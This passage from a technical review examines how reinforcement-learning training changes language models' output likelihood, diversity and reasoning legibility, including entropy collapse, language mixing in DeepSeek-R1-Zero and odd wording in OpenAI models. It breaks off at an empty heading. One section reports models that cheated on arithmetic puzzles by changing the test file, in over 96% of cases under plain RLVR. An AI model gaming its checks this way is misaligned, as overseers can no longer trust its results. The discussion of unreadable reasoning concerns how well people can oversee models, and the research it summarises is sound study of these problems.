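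### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) examined which correct replies gain probability. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A program checks every step of a proof, so the model can't earn a reward by guessing the right answer. The training set had 9,600 theorems, and the model wrote 32 proofs of each.

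Ordinary GRPO improved results with up to 16 attempts, but made them worse than the starting model's at large numbers of attempts, up to 512. The researchers took the correct proofs from the first 800 problems, ranked each theorem's proofs by their probability under the starting model, and checked whether training had made them more likely. Training had usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs, but almost never that of the least likely.

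Their remedy reduces the reward for likely proofs. A correct proof earns

1 − 0.25(*G* − rank)/*G*,

where *G* is the number of proofs in the batch and the most probable proof has rank 0. The most probable correct proof earns 0.75, and the rarest earns almost 1. Wrong proofs still earn nothing.

Such a reward favours low-likelihood text, so it should raise surprisal. If B and D are correct and earn 0.75 and 1, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 gives D a probability of 38% instead of 5%. Average surprisal under the reference model rises from 1.75 to 2.74 nats. He and colleagues did not report surprisal. In their experiments, though, the number of distinct proofs dropped early in training and later recovered, and the rarest correct proofs became the most likely to gain probability.

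During one pass through the training set, the unchanged starting model solved 7,707 theorems, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the best version with a reward for rarity 8,065. That version also had a KL penalty five times as large and took two optimisation passes over each batch. With those two changes but no rarity reward, the model solved 8,008, so most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO didn't depend on the rarity reward. The second optimisation pass probably helps because the algorithm stops raising a proof's probability once it has risen by a set amount, so the second pass works on rarer proofs.

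Reward training doesn't always lower a model's success rate over many attempts, even with the standard algorithm, GRPO. In the same study, DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version of the prover, which was also trained with GRPO, solved 87.5% of the 200 held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the version it started from.

### Entropy collapse

Narrowing also lowers the model's own entropy, but low entropy alone doesn't show that its text has become likely under the reference model.

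Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this fall in eleven open models from four families, using three training algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73%, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Entropy then kept sliding toward zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

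*R* = −*a* eᴴ + *b*,

where *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. Since eᴴ is 1 when entropy is zero, performance can't rise above *b* − *a*. A curve fitted to the first 36 updates predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

They explain the fall with a short calculation. If an update changes each token's score by Δ*z*, entropy changes by approximately

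−Cov(ln π, Δ*z*),

where the covariance is over the tokens the model might write next. Entropy falls when the update raises likely tokens or lowers unlikely ones. It rises when an unlikely token turns out well or a likely one turns out badly. If only A is correct among the four replies, entropy falls from the start. If B and D are correct, entropy rises at first, then falls as B takes over. In real runs the covariance was positive most of the time, presumably because these models' likely tokens are more often good than bad.

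*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop. A model with lower entropy explores less, finds fewer new correct replies, and so reinforces an even narrower set.

The ceiling of *b* − *a* applies only without intervention to keep entropy from falling. Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty just for the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their training code, this kept entropy at more than ten times the level where ordinary GRPO plateaus. Average performance on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. The link between entropy and performance therefore describes how these runs usually go, but it isn't fixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes conflicting findings on whether entropy itself causes better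 or worse performance.

Reinforcing correct replies seems to cause most of the narrowing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) cites work in which penalising wrong replies alone improved pass@*k* at every *k*, while reinforcing only correct replies reduced variety. This makes sense with small batches, because reinforcing a sampled correct reply takes probability from unsampled correct replies, while penalising a wrong reply gives them some.

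The evidence on ordinary KL penalties is inconsistent. Cui and colleagues found them ineffective against entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a very small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, helped to preserve entropy during long training. In He's experiment, a larger penalty prevented the drop in success over many attempts but brought little gain. In Yue's, a coefficient of 0.001 greatly reduced success over 128 attempts. These runs differ in models, tasks and training code, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

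### Solutions the base model almost never writes

Other studies dispute that reward training only redistributes probability among answers the model could already produce. The best-known, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks. It reported gains over the starting model at many values of *k*, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much larger training runs could overtake the base model, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But *ProRL* counts against the claim that reward training can only sharpen a model.

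*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new solutions could arise because training improves the small steps from which a model builds a long solution, until the model can combine them in ways it couldn't before. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the whole solution about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any test to detect. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model completes the solution about 4% of the time.

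A tuned model can write solutions that are practically absent from its base model's samples, even though the text is quite likely, token by token, under the base model. In that example, the 30 correct choices add about 21 nats of surprisal under the base model, or only 0.035 nats per token over a 600-token solution. Whether reward training creates new abilities is therefore largely a separate question from whether it produces low-likelihood text.

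*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the effect of training depends on whether it includes something that changes which behaviour the model can reach, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information, and not on whether it is called "reinforcement learning". If training only reweights replies that the model already produces occasionally, narrowing is the more likely result. This distinction seems sensible, but it is hard to apply because there is no sharp lower limit on how often a model must produce a reply for it to count as "occasional".

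### Why training on a model's own samples stays close to home

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a related reason to expect modest change. It finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does at the same performance on a new task. This is because many different models could solve the new task, and training on the model's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever replies the dataset contains, however far they are from the model's own.

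Suppose B and D are the correct replies among the four. A model that is always right must then diverge from the original by at least 1.56 nats (−ln 0.21), and it reaches that minimum by keeping B and D in their original proportions. Fine-tuning on an answer key that contains only D would move the model 4.61 nats away. A reward-trained model that has collapsed entirely onto B is only 1.61 nats away, close to the minimum. So a preference for nearby solutions doesn't protect variety, because collapsing onto a common correct reply adds very little divergence.

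The preference is also only relative. If D is the only correct reply, every method has to move the model 4.61 nats to make it always right, so a new task can still require a large drift.

### Less variety after training on human preferences

Models trained with RLHF also lose variety, even though their rewards come from human judgements rather than from checking the answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but their outputs were considerably less varied by several measures. Less varied text isn't always more likely, though, as the over-optimised Reddit summaries showed.

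Before that study, the loss of variety was already known as "mode collapse". *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on the forum LessWrong, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to open-ended questions. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus at first attributed this to RLHF, and many readers took the essay as a description of what reinforcement learning does to language models.

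OpenAI had actually trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. It used reinforcement learning for the successor, text-davinci-003. The examples in the essay therefore can't show that reinforcement learning causes mode collapse.

Narrowing in a model trained to imitate only top-rated samples from an earlier model doesn't rule out reward optimisation as a cause. The training target is the earlier model's distribution restricted to top-rated replies, which is also the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward with a vanishing KL penalty, where "right" means top-rated. Selecting outputs by score can therefore narrow a model whether the developer then uses reinforcement learning or ordinary next-token training.

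## Unusual language in the reasoning of models trained on correct answers

The evidence for sharpening makes it hard to explain why some models trained with RLVR produce reasoning that hardly anyone would write. They switch languages partway through, or use ordinary words such as "vantage" and "marinade" in ways that readers can't follow.

In the plain version of RLVR, nothing in the reward prevents this. A reply consists of a chain of thought *z* and an answer, and the expected reward for a question is

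Σ π(*z*) π(correct answer | *z*),

where the sum runs over all possible chains. Wording matters only through its effect on the answer. If a chain in plain English and a chain in a jumble of English and Chinese both lead to the right answer 80% of the time, they are worth the same.

This explains why odd wording can survive, but not why it would become common. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so a stray word becomes more likely when the reply containing it is correct and less likely when that reply is wrong. If the word has no effect on correctness, these updates cancel on average and its frequency only drifts randomly. A steady rise needs another cause. For example, the word might help the model reach the answer, or a training setting might favour improbable tokens.

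Researchers had met a similar problem in programs trained to communicate with each other. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had a "speaker" model describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a "listener" model could pick it out. The speaker earned 1 point if the listener chose correctly and lost 1 point otherwise. It had first learned English by captioning images, and fine-tuning on the game's reward made it forget part of what it had learned, which the researchers call language drift. One remedy was a KL penalty. Another was to freeze the captioning model and train the speaker only to choose among 20 of its captions. Human listeners understood the speaker that chose among captions best.

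Low likelihood reveals only some of this drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, separates structural drift, which log-likelihood under the pretrained model can measure, from pragmatic drift, where the speaker and listener models settle on a meaning that a person wouldn't take from the message. For example, the two models might come to use "Mike is scared of the bear" for any scene with a fire. A person would misunderstand the sentence, but it would still be ordinary English with an ordinary likelihood.

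### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case in a large model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek R1. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain.

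The training included a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), but every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore pulled the model toward a recent version of itself rather than toward the base model. Over the run's 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods, a very rare pattern that doubled in frequency each period could become 67 million times as common.

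DeepSeek's developers added a language-consistency reward when training R1, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance in their tests, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

The reward for keeping to one language is fairly weak. A 500-word English chain with 25 Chinese words in it scores 0.95 instead of 1, while a correct answer is worth a full point. Switching languages that much would still increase the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The reward also doesn't penalise odd English, so an English chain full of misplaced "vantages" still scores 1.

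The slight loss of performance is consistent with some language switches helping the model, but doesn't prove that they do, because adding any second training goal can reduce performance on the first. Mixed text also isn't necessarily improbable under the base model, which was trained on a great deal of text in both languages. Sullivan and Koller point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that bilingual people switch languages too.

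### Illegible reasoning in R1 and OpenAI's models

Later discussion often returned to a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing it considerably harmed performance. This would mean the models were using text that people couldn't read.

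At least for R1, much of the nonsense seems to have come from the server running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host. The test used 100 hard science questions from GPQA Diamond without their answer options. R1 wrote three replies to each question, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was.

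| | Jose's data (host: Targon) | Re-run (host: Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Replies scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the first host's replies were least legible (an average score of 7 or more), 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference. nostalgebraist calls the worst text "token soup" because it looks almost like tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, and blames a faulty setup for it.

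Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also marked some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. But Jose still thought the signs that models make some use of illegible text were worth attention. Such text might be better than no text but worse than plain reasoning, and nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run can't rule this out. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall.

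Removing a strange passage also doesn't isolate the effect of its wording, because it takes out any useful steps mixed in and leaves the model with less text to work from. Replacing the passage with a plain paraphrase, or with unrelated text of the same length, would better test whether the strange words themselves matter.

The odd wording in OpenAI's models is probably not caused by an outside host's misconfigured server, since OpenAI serves these models itself. The reasoning of o3, a model from 2025, overuses certain real words, including "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers". nostalgebraist found that o3's reasoning on GPQA typically starts out odd but readable and soon becomes much harder to follow, while R1's stays fluent on a properly configured server. Sullivan and Koller reprint reasoning from GPT-5 that METR, which evaluates AI models, found in testing. It has lines such as "Ear illusions"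 shortly before the ordinary "Now final code steps".

Nobody outside the company can say how common such passages are. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the weirdness was real but thought the published examples were cherry-picked. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and warns about the limits of using another language model to judge legibility.

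### Shorthand, residue or artefact

Unusual language in a model's reasoning could be a private shorthand that helps the model think. If so, replacing it should reduce accuracy, and pressure to be brief should produce more of it. It could also be text that doesn't help the model but that the reward doesn't penalise, in which case the model should do as well without it. Or it could be an artefact of how people train or run the model, in which case it should disappear when those settings change.

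*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports a deliberate attempt to produce strange reasoning. The team used GRPO to train small models that had already learned from R1's outputs. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for entropy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more nonsense words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy on school mathematics held steady or rose. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, there was little or no nonsense.

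Training at a high temperature probably produces unusual language by making the model sample unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.5, a token with a probability of one in a thousand gets a weight of one in a hundred before rescaling. The model has to solve problems with these stray tokens in its text, and when it succeeds, training reinforces them along with everything else. A model trained this way for longer, on harder problems, wrote some nonsense even at a temperature of 1.

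The nonsense words didn't appear to contribute to the reasoning, since all the steps needed for the answer stayed readable between them. Many of the same words appeared in separate runs, which suggests that they came from something in the starting model rather than from a code developed separately in each run.

The team also tested whether a length penalty would lead a model to develop shorthand. A correct answer earned 1 point, minus 0.002 for each token above or below a target. With a target of 50 tokens on every problem, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculation. When the target shrank gradually to between 0 and 200, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the reasoning stayed mostly legible. The model did not develop a working shorthand in either case.

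A third experiment used a negative KL penalty, which rewarded models for diverging from the reference model. The models often solved the problem in plain steps and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, presumably because this was the easiest way to diverge without risking the answer.

In these small models, the strange text looks like residue from unusual settings. Larger models trained for longer might behave differently. One commenter on the post suggests that residue could turn into shorthand, because a model that already writes gibberish may gradually learn to make some use of it. Removal tests would then give different results at different points in training. It is still unknown whether the strange text in OpenAI's models is residue or shorthand. Finding out would require editing the hidden reasoning and checking whether the answers change, which outsiders can't normally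 do.

People also disagree about whether answer-only training leads to drift by default. Anthropic's Claude models reason in readable English, which some commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* count as evidence that it doesn't. Others think that Anthropic's training puts pressure on the reasoning text, directly or indirectly, so Claude isn't evidence of what would happen without that pressure. Even if they are right, a leading model can apparently reason readably. Claude's prose still has some oddities. Sullivan and Koller quote "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

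### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller try to settle what reward training permits by giving formal proofs, which they believe are the first on the subject. They define a model's language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. Both are treated as distributions over texts, each consisting of a chain of thought and its answer. They assume the human distribution is unknown but fixed, and that it gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

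Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They treat a training run as any series of models whose average reward never falls. To prove the theorem, they build such a series by mixing the starting model with a model that always writes the chain people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Increasing the second model's share never lowers the reward. As its share approaches 100%, the probability of every chain that people do write approaches zero, and the divergence grows without limit.

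The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning can move a model only a finite distance from human language. Here a run is any series of models whose loss on the training distribution never rises. A model in a run can't stop producing a text that occurs in the data, because that would raise the loss.

According to the third theorem, any cap on drift lowers the maximum reward a model can reach. The model with the highest possible reward gives only right answers. People sometimes give wrong ones, so this model assigns zero probability to some texts that people write, and its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into any capped model raises the reward, so loosening the cap always raises the maximum. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the most advanced models can't keep improving through RLVR without drifting further.

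The proofs appear sound, but much depends on the definition of drift as forward KL divergence, which penalises poor coverage of human text more than strange output. Suppose people solve a problem in three equally common ways. A narrow model writes one of them 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1%. 90% of the time, a second model writes a string of gibberish that people would write with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and otherwise it imitates people perfectly. By this definition, the narrow model has drifted further.

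| | People | Narrow model | Gibberish model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift as Sullivan and Koller define it (nats) | 0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Average surprisal of the whole text under the human distribution (nats) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 415 |

The narrow model has drifted further by their measure, even though everything it writes is ordinary and exactly as likely as human text. The measure therefore counts sharpening as drift, so proving that drift can grow without limit doesn't prove that text can become strange. Average surprisal easily distinguishes the two models.

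The first theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference model stays fixed, the penalised optimum can't cut any text's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Its drift can therefore exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the limit would be 1,000 nats if the reference model had stayed fixed, but DeepSeek didn't keep it fixed.

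The proven ceiling for fine-tuning is finite but can be enormous. It grows with the largest ratio of any text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. If some text is 10⁵⁰ times rarer in the data than in human language, the ceiling is around 10⁵⁰ nats or more. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that, in practice, a fine-tuning run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

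The third theorem applies even if the reasoning doesn't change. Suppose people reason correctly about a problem but write down the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning exactly but makes this mistake less often. At 99.9% accuracy the model's drift is 0.37 nats, and at 99.9999% it is 1.06. A cap on drift of just over one nat would therefore reduce this model's reward by about a millionth.

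Sullivan and Koller accept that changes to the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they argue that most human reasoning on hard tasks is wrong, so a model that kept this reasoning and added correct answers would be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that a few people do write. If people solve a problem 1% of the time, a model that reproduces their successful solutions 99.9% of the time has a drift of 6.8 nats, even though every chain of thought could still be plain, correct human reasoning. Sullivan and Koller plan to test whether limiting drift lowers reward but have not yet done so.

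### An experiment on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller's experiment tests a separate hypothesis about when drift happens in practice. They expect new language to appear when a task is new to the model, because training then has to find new behaviour. If the base model can already solve the task, training only has to sharpen that ability, and little else should change, as *RL's Razor* would predict.

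They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model separately with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs. The models were small enough that GSM8K could stand in for a hard new task.

The base models often answered the question and then kept generating new questions and answers, so the first answer in a reply was right more often than the last. A model whose first answers were often correct mainly needed to learn when to stop. Judged by first answers, GSM8K was a new task for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after answering.

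To estimate legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models then predicted the original model's answer, correct or not, from each fragment without the question. A second test instead used models from the other runs with the same base model and training method to make the predictions. The differences in the table summarise all ten points, and a negative number means the RLVR chains were less legible than those from the fine-tuned models.

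| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
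| Difference with readers from other runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. RLVR reduced legibility for the two models for which the task was new and left it unchanged for Qwen, and accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. But there are only three models and one dataset. Because Qwen is the only model for which the task wasn't new, any other difference between it and the other two could have produced the same result.

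The legibility test also measures something narrower than drift. Its score depends partly on the order of the steps, because a reader can guess the answer early if the chain reaches it early. The printed examples are stilted but mostly readable. In one, a Llama model trained with RLVR was asked how much a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount. It wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100", then subtracted $30 and correctly gave $70. The quoted sentence should refer to the grooming rather than the dog, but it is far less strange than "Ear illusions", as the researchers acknowledge.

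They also conclude that each RLVR run drifts in its own direction, because Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at reading one another's output than the fine-tuned models were. But the fine-tuned runs all imitate the same written solutions, which gives them an advantage in this comparison. RLVR runs have no shared examples of style to imitate, so they could differ more even if each one wrote plain English.

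Further checks showed that the models used the content of their reasoning, not just its length. Replacing a chain of reasoning with one of similar length from another problem substantially lowered the probability of the original answer, by 0.69 on average in one Llama run. The calculations in the chain could account for the whole effect, so this doesn't show that the odd phrases were useful.

None of these tests measured likelihood. Scoring the chains under the base model and under a separate model trained on human-written solutions would show directly whether RLVR had made them less likely.

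### Rewarding answers that look human-written

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to whether limiting drift reduces performance. It adds a second model to RLVR, called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the trained model's outputs. A correct reply's reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote it, and an incorrect reply's reward is zero.

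With ideal training, the discriminator's estimate for any feature is *h*/(*h* + *m*), where *h* is how often the feature occurs in human examples and *m* is how often it occurs in the model's outputs. Suppose 2% of human bug fixes rewrite the whole program, but 60% of the model's do. A correct rewrite then receives a reward of 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03, and a correct small edit receives 0.98/1.38, or about 0.71. As the model shifts to small edits, the two frequencies converge and the estimate approaches one half. Overusing an ordinary feature also lowers the reward, so the method discourages loss of variety as well as strange output.

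In the bug-fixing experiment, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with plain RLVR. The edits closely matched human fixes in size, while the model trained with plain RLVR often rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. In story writing, the share of stories that a language-model judge rated above human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Plain RLVR scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

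In the third task, the models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by changing the test file. The discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and held cheating to about 1%. With plain RLVR, cheating stayed above 96%, even with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. Damani and colleagues argue that a penalty on single tokens misses properties of the whole text. But the penalty was also too small to matter, as it often is for fluent reward hacking. The examples for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. If the starting model cheated that often, the penalty for always cheating would be only 0.023 points at that β.

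These results are consistent with the third theorem, which only concerns the highest reward possible under a cap. In the puzzle task, the cheating models earned more of the measured reward than the discriminator's model, which fits the theorem, but the discriminator's model solved far more puzzles. Where the reward is faulty, a limit on drift can lower the measured reward and improve real performance. In bug fixing, where the tests were harder to cheat, resembling human work reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

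But the discriminator never saw any reasoning, because Damani and colleagues removed the chain of thought before it judged the bug fixes and puzzles, and the story model wrote none. The models that did reason could therefore have used any language without affecting the discriminator's judgement. The experiments show that models can learn to give human-like answers with little loss of performance, but they don't test whether the same is true of human-like reasoning. The most direct evidence on that is still the slight loss of performance that DeepSeek found with its language-consistency reward.

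A discriminator could also be applied to the reasoning chain, but it would have to be trained on examples of human reasoning, and the bug-fixing data contained only finished code. If Sullivan and Koller are right about when drift occurs, written human reasoning is hardest to find for the tasks that most need such a check.

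## How average log-likelihood changes with the length of the text

An out-of-place word such as "vantage" lowers the total log-likelihood of a chain of thought by the same amount however long the chain is, but it lowers the average per token less in a longer chain.

The total log-likelihood never rises as a text gets longer, but the average per token rises when the next token has a lower surprisal than the average so far, and falls when it has a higher one. For "She poured the cold tea", the total after each token is −3.0, −7.6, −8.5, −12.4 and −14.7, while the average is −3.00, −3.80, −2.84, −3.11 and −2.95.

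Some researchers plot this running average against length. Others plot the surprisal at each position, averaged over many texts, which shows changes sooner. If surprisal drops from 3 nats to 2 after the 100th token, a plot by position shows the full drop immediately, but the running average is still 2.5 at the 200th token.

### Where the average settles

A long text's average surprisal under the model that wrote it is close to the average entropy of the model's token distributions at each step. Mudireddy and colleagues proved this by extending a classical theorem, the asymptotic equipartition property. Older versions assumed that tokens are nearly independent or that the source's statistics don't change over time, and neither is true of a language model. The new proof only requires that every token the model can produce has at least some fixed minimum probability, such as one in ten billion.

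At every position, the surprisal of the chosen token equals the entropy on average, whatever came before, so tokens that are more surprising than expected tend to cancel out those that are less surprising. If surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 nats around the entropy at each position, the average surprisal typically differs from the average entropy by about 0.28 nats over 50 tokens and about 0.06 nats over 1,000 tokens.

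Mudireddy and colleagues checked this on long texts from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using top-*k* sampling with *k* = 100. The running average stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy in every case. Some of the longest texts were repetitive or ungrammatical, but the theorem holds however bad the text is. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) reports the same behaviour in a tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the spread in average surprisal between replies shrank quickly within the first 50 tokens.

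The theorem allows average log-likelihood under the writing model to keep changing as the text gets longer. If entropy rises or falls along the text, the average moves in the opposite direction.

When a model other than the writer scores the text, the simplest case is a writer that draws every token independently from the same distribution. As the text gets longer, the average surprisal per token approaches the writer's entropy per token plus the KL divergence per token from the writer to the scoring model. The relation that holds on average over many replies therefore also holds approximately for a single long text.

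For real models, both the entropy and the divergence vary with position in the text. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each position, so it could all come from the opening or build up steadily. The table compares 20 nats of divergence at the start of a reply with 0.05 nats at every token.

| Length in tokens | 20 nats at the start: total | 20 nats at the start: per token | Steady 0.05 nats: total | Steady 0.05 nats: per token |
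|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.05 |

At 400 tokens the two cases have the same total and the same average, so researchers can't distinguish them using a KL figure for replies of that length alone. A steady excess this small is also hard to detect in a single text. With the same per-token standard deviation of 2 nats, a text would need about 6,400 tokens for an excess of 0.05 nats per token to reach two standard deviations of the average. Researchers can detect it in much shorter texts by averaging over many of them.

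### Human writing

In 2002, the linguists Genzel and Charniak proposed that the surprisal of human writing stays level through a document when each word is predicted from all of the preceding text, a principle called entropy rate constancy. The models they used predict each word from only the few words before it, and under those models surprisal rose as the document went on.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the principle of entropy rate constancy holds. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) tested it with neural models, including GPT-2 XL, and found no clear evidence for it. Cao and colleagues say their curves for human text support it, although some fell slightly. The disagreement seems to be partly about how flat a curve has to be to count as constant.

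*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) has the longest curves of surprisal against context length. It measures the surprisal of human text under four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, given more and more of the preceding text. For web pages, surprisal was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. It declined similarly for Wikipedia articles. For poems, it was higher throughout and seemed to level off.

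About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the model was almost certain of, and half from a general shift toward lower entropy. The near-certain tokens presumably include names and phrases that the text has already used. The curve for web pages includes only documents long enough to cover the whole range, so its fall wasn't caused by short, unpredictable pages dropping out.

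The shape of the curve depends on the scoring model. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from short contexts soon became nearly as good as they would get, while its predictions deep into long texts improved much more slowly. A weak model that makes little use of distant text may therefore produce a flat or rising curve where a better model produces a falling one. This could explain some of the disagreement about constancy.

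Under a good base model, the average log-likelihood per token of human prose rises slowly with length. A 2,000-token essay tends to have a higher average than a 200-token note by the same person, so researchers comparing human and machine text need to match lengths even when they use averages.

They also need to avoid text that the model has memorised. Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits, or 0.08 nats, per token on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*. The excerpt's surprisal was even lower, so it was more likely than tokens sampled from the model at the same positions would have been on average.

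### Text from imitation-trained models

Without truncation, an imitation-trained model's text usually becomes less predictable as it goes on. In Braverman and colleagues' plots, entropy began near the model's surprisal on human text and then rose quickly. The gap reached 0.95 nats per word for GPT-2 but only 0.21 for another transformer trained on a news corpus. The equipartition result implies that such text also becomes less likely on average under the model that generated it.

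In an extreme example, even a nearly perfect model can generate text that becomes much less predictable as it gets longer. Suppose that at each word, the model has a one in a thousand chance of switching permanently to picking words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that ordinary text has an entropy of 3 nats per word. On human text, the model's loss is only about 0.001 nats per word higher than a perfect model's. But the average entropy of its own samples is 3.7 nats at the 100th word and 7.9 at the 1,000th, because by then 63% of the samples have switched to random words.

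Truncated sampling can reverse the direction in which average log-likelihood changes with length. *Mirostat* (2020) reports that, with some settings, longer texts from top-*k* and nucleus sampling fall into either a "boredom trap" or a "confusion trap". The boredom trap presumably occurs when truncation is too tight and the text starts to repeat itself, and the confusion trap when truncation is too loose.

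In a boredom trap, the average log-likelihood rises toward zero as the text gets longer. In the invented example of a text that only repeats "superb", the first 50 words had a total log-likelihood of −22.7, or −0.45 per token. If the loop continues to 200 words, with each added word still at −0.1 nats, the total falls to −37.7 but the average rises to −0.19.

Nucleus sampling is easier to tune than top-*k* sampling because the logarithm of perplexity changes almost linearly with *p* but very unevenly with *k*. *Mirostat* introduces a decoding method that holds the text's perplexity near a chosen target, which avoids both the repetition that comes with falling perplexity and the incoherence that comes with rising perplexity. For a given model, repetition depended on the text's perplexity, not on the sampling method. Larger models repeated themselves less at the same perplexity.

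### Text from tuned models

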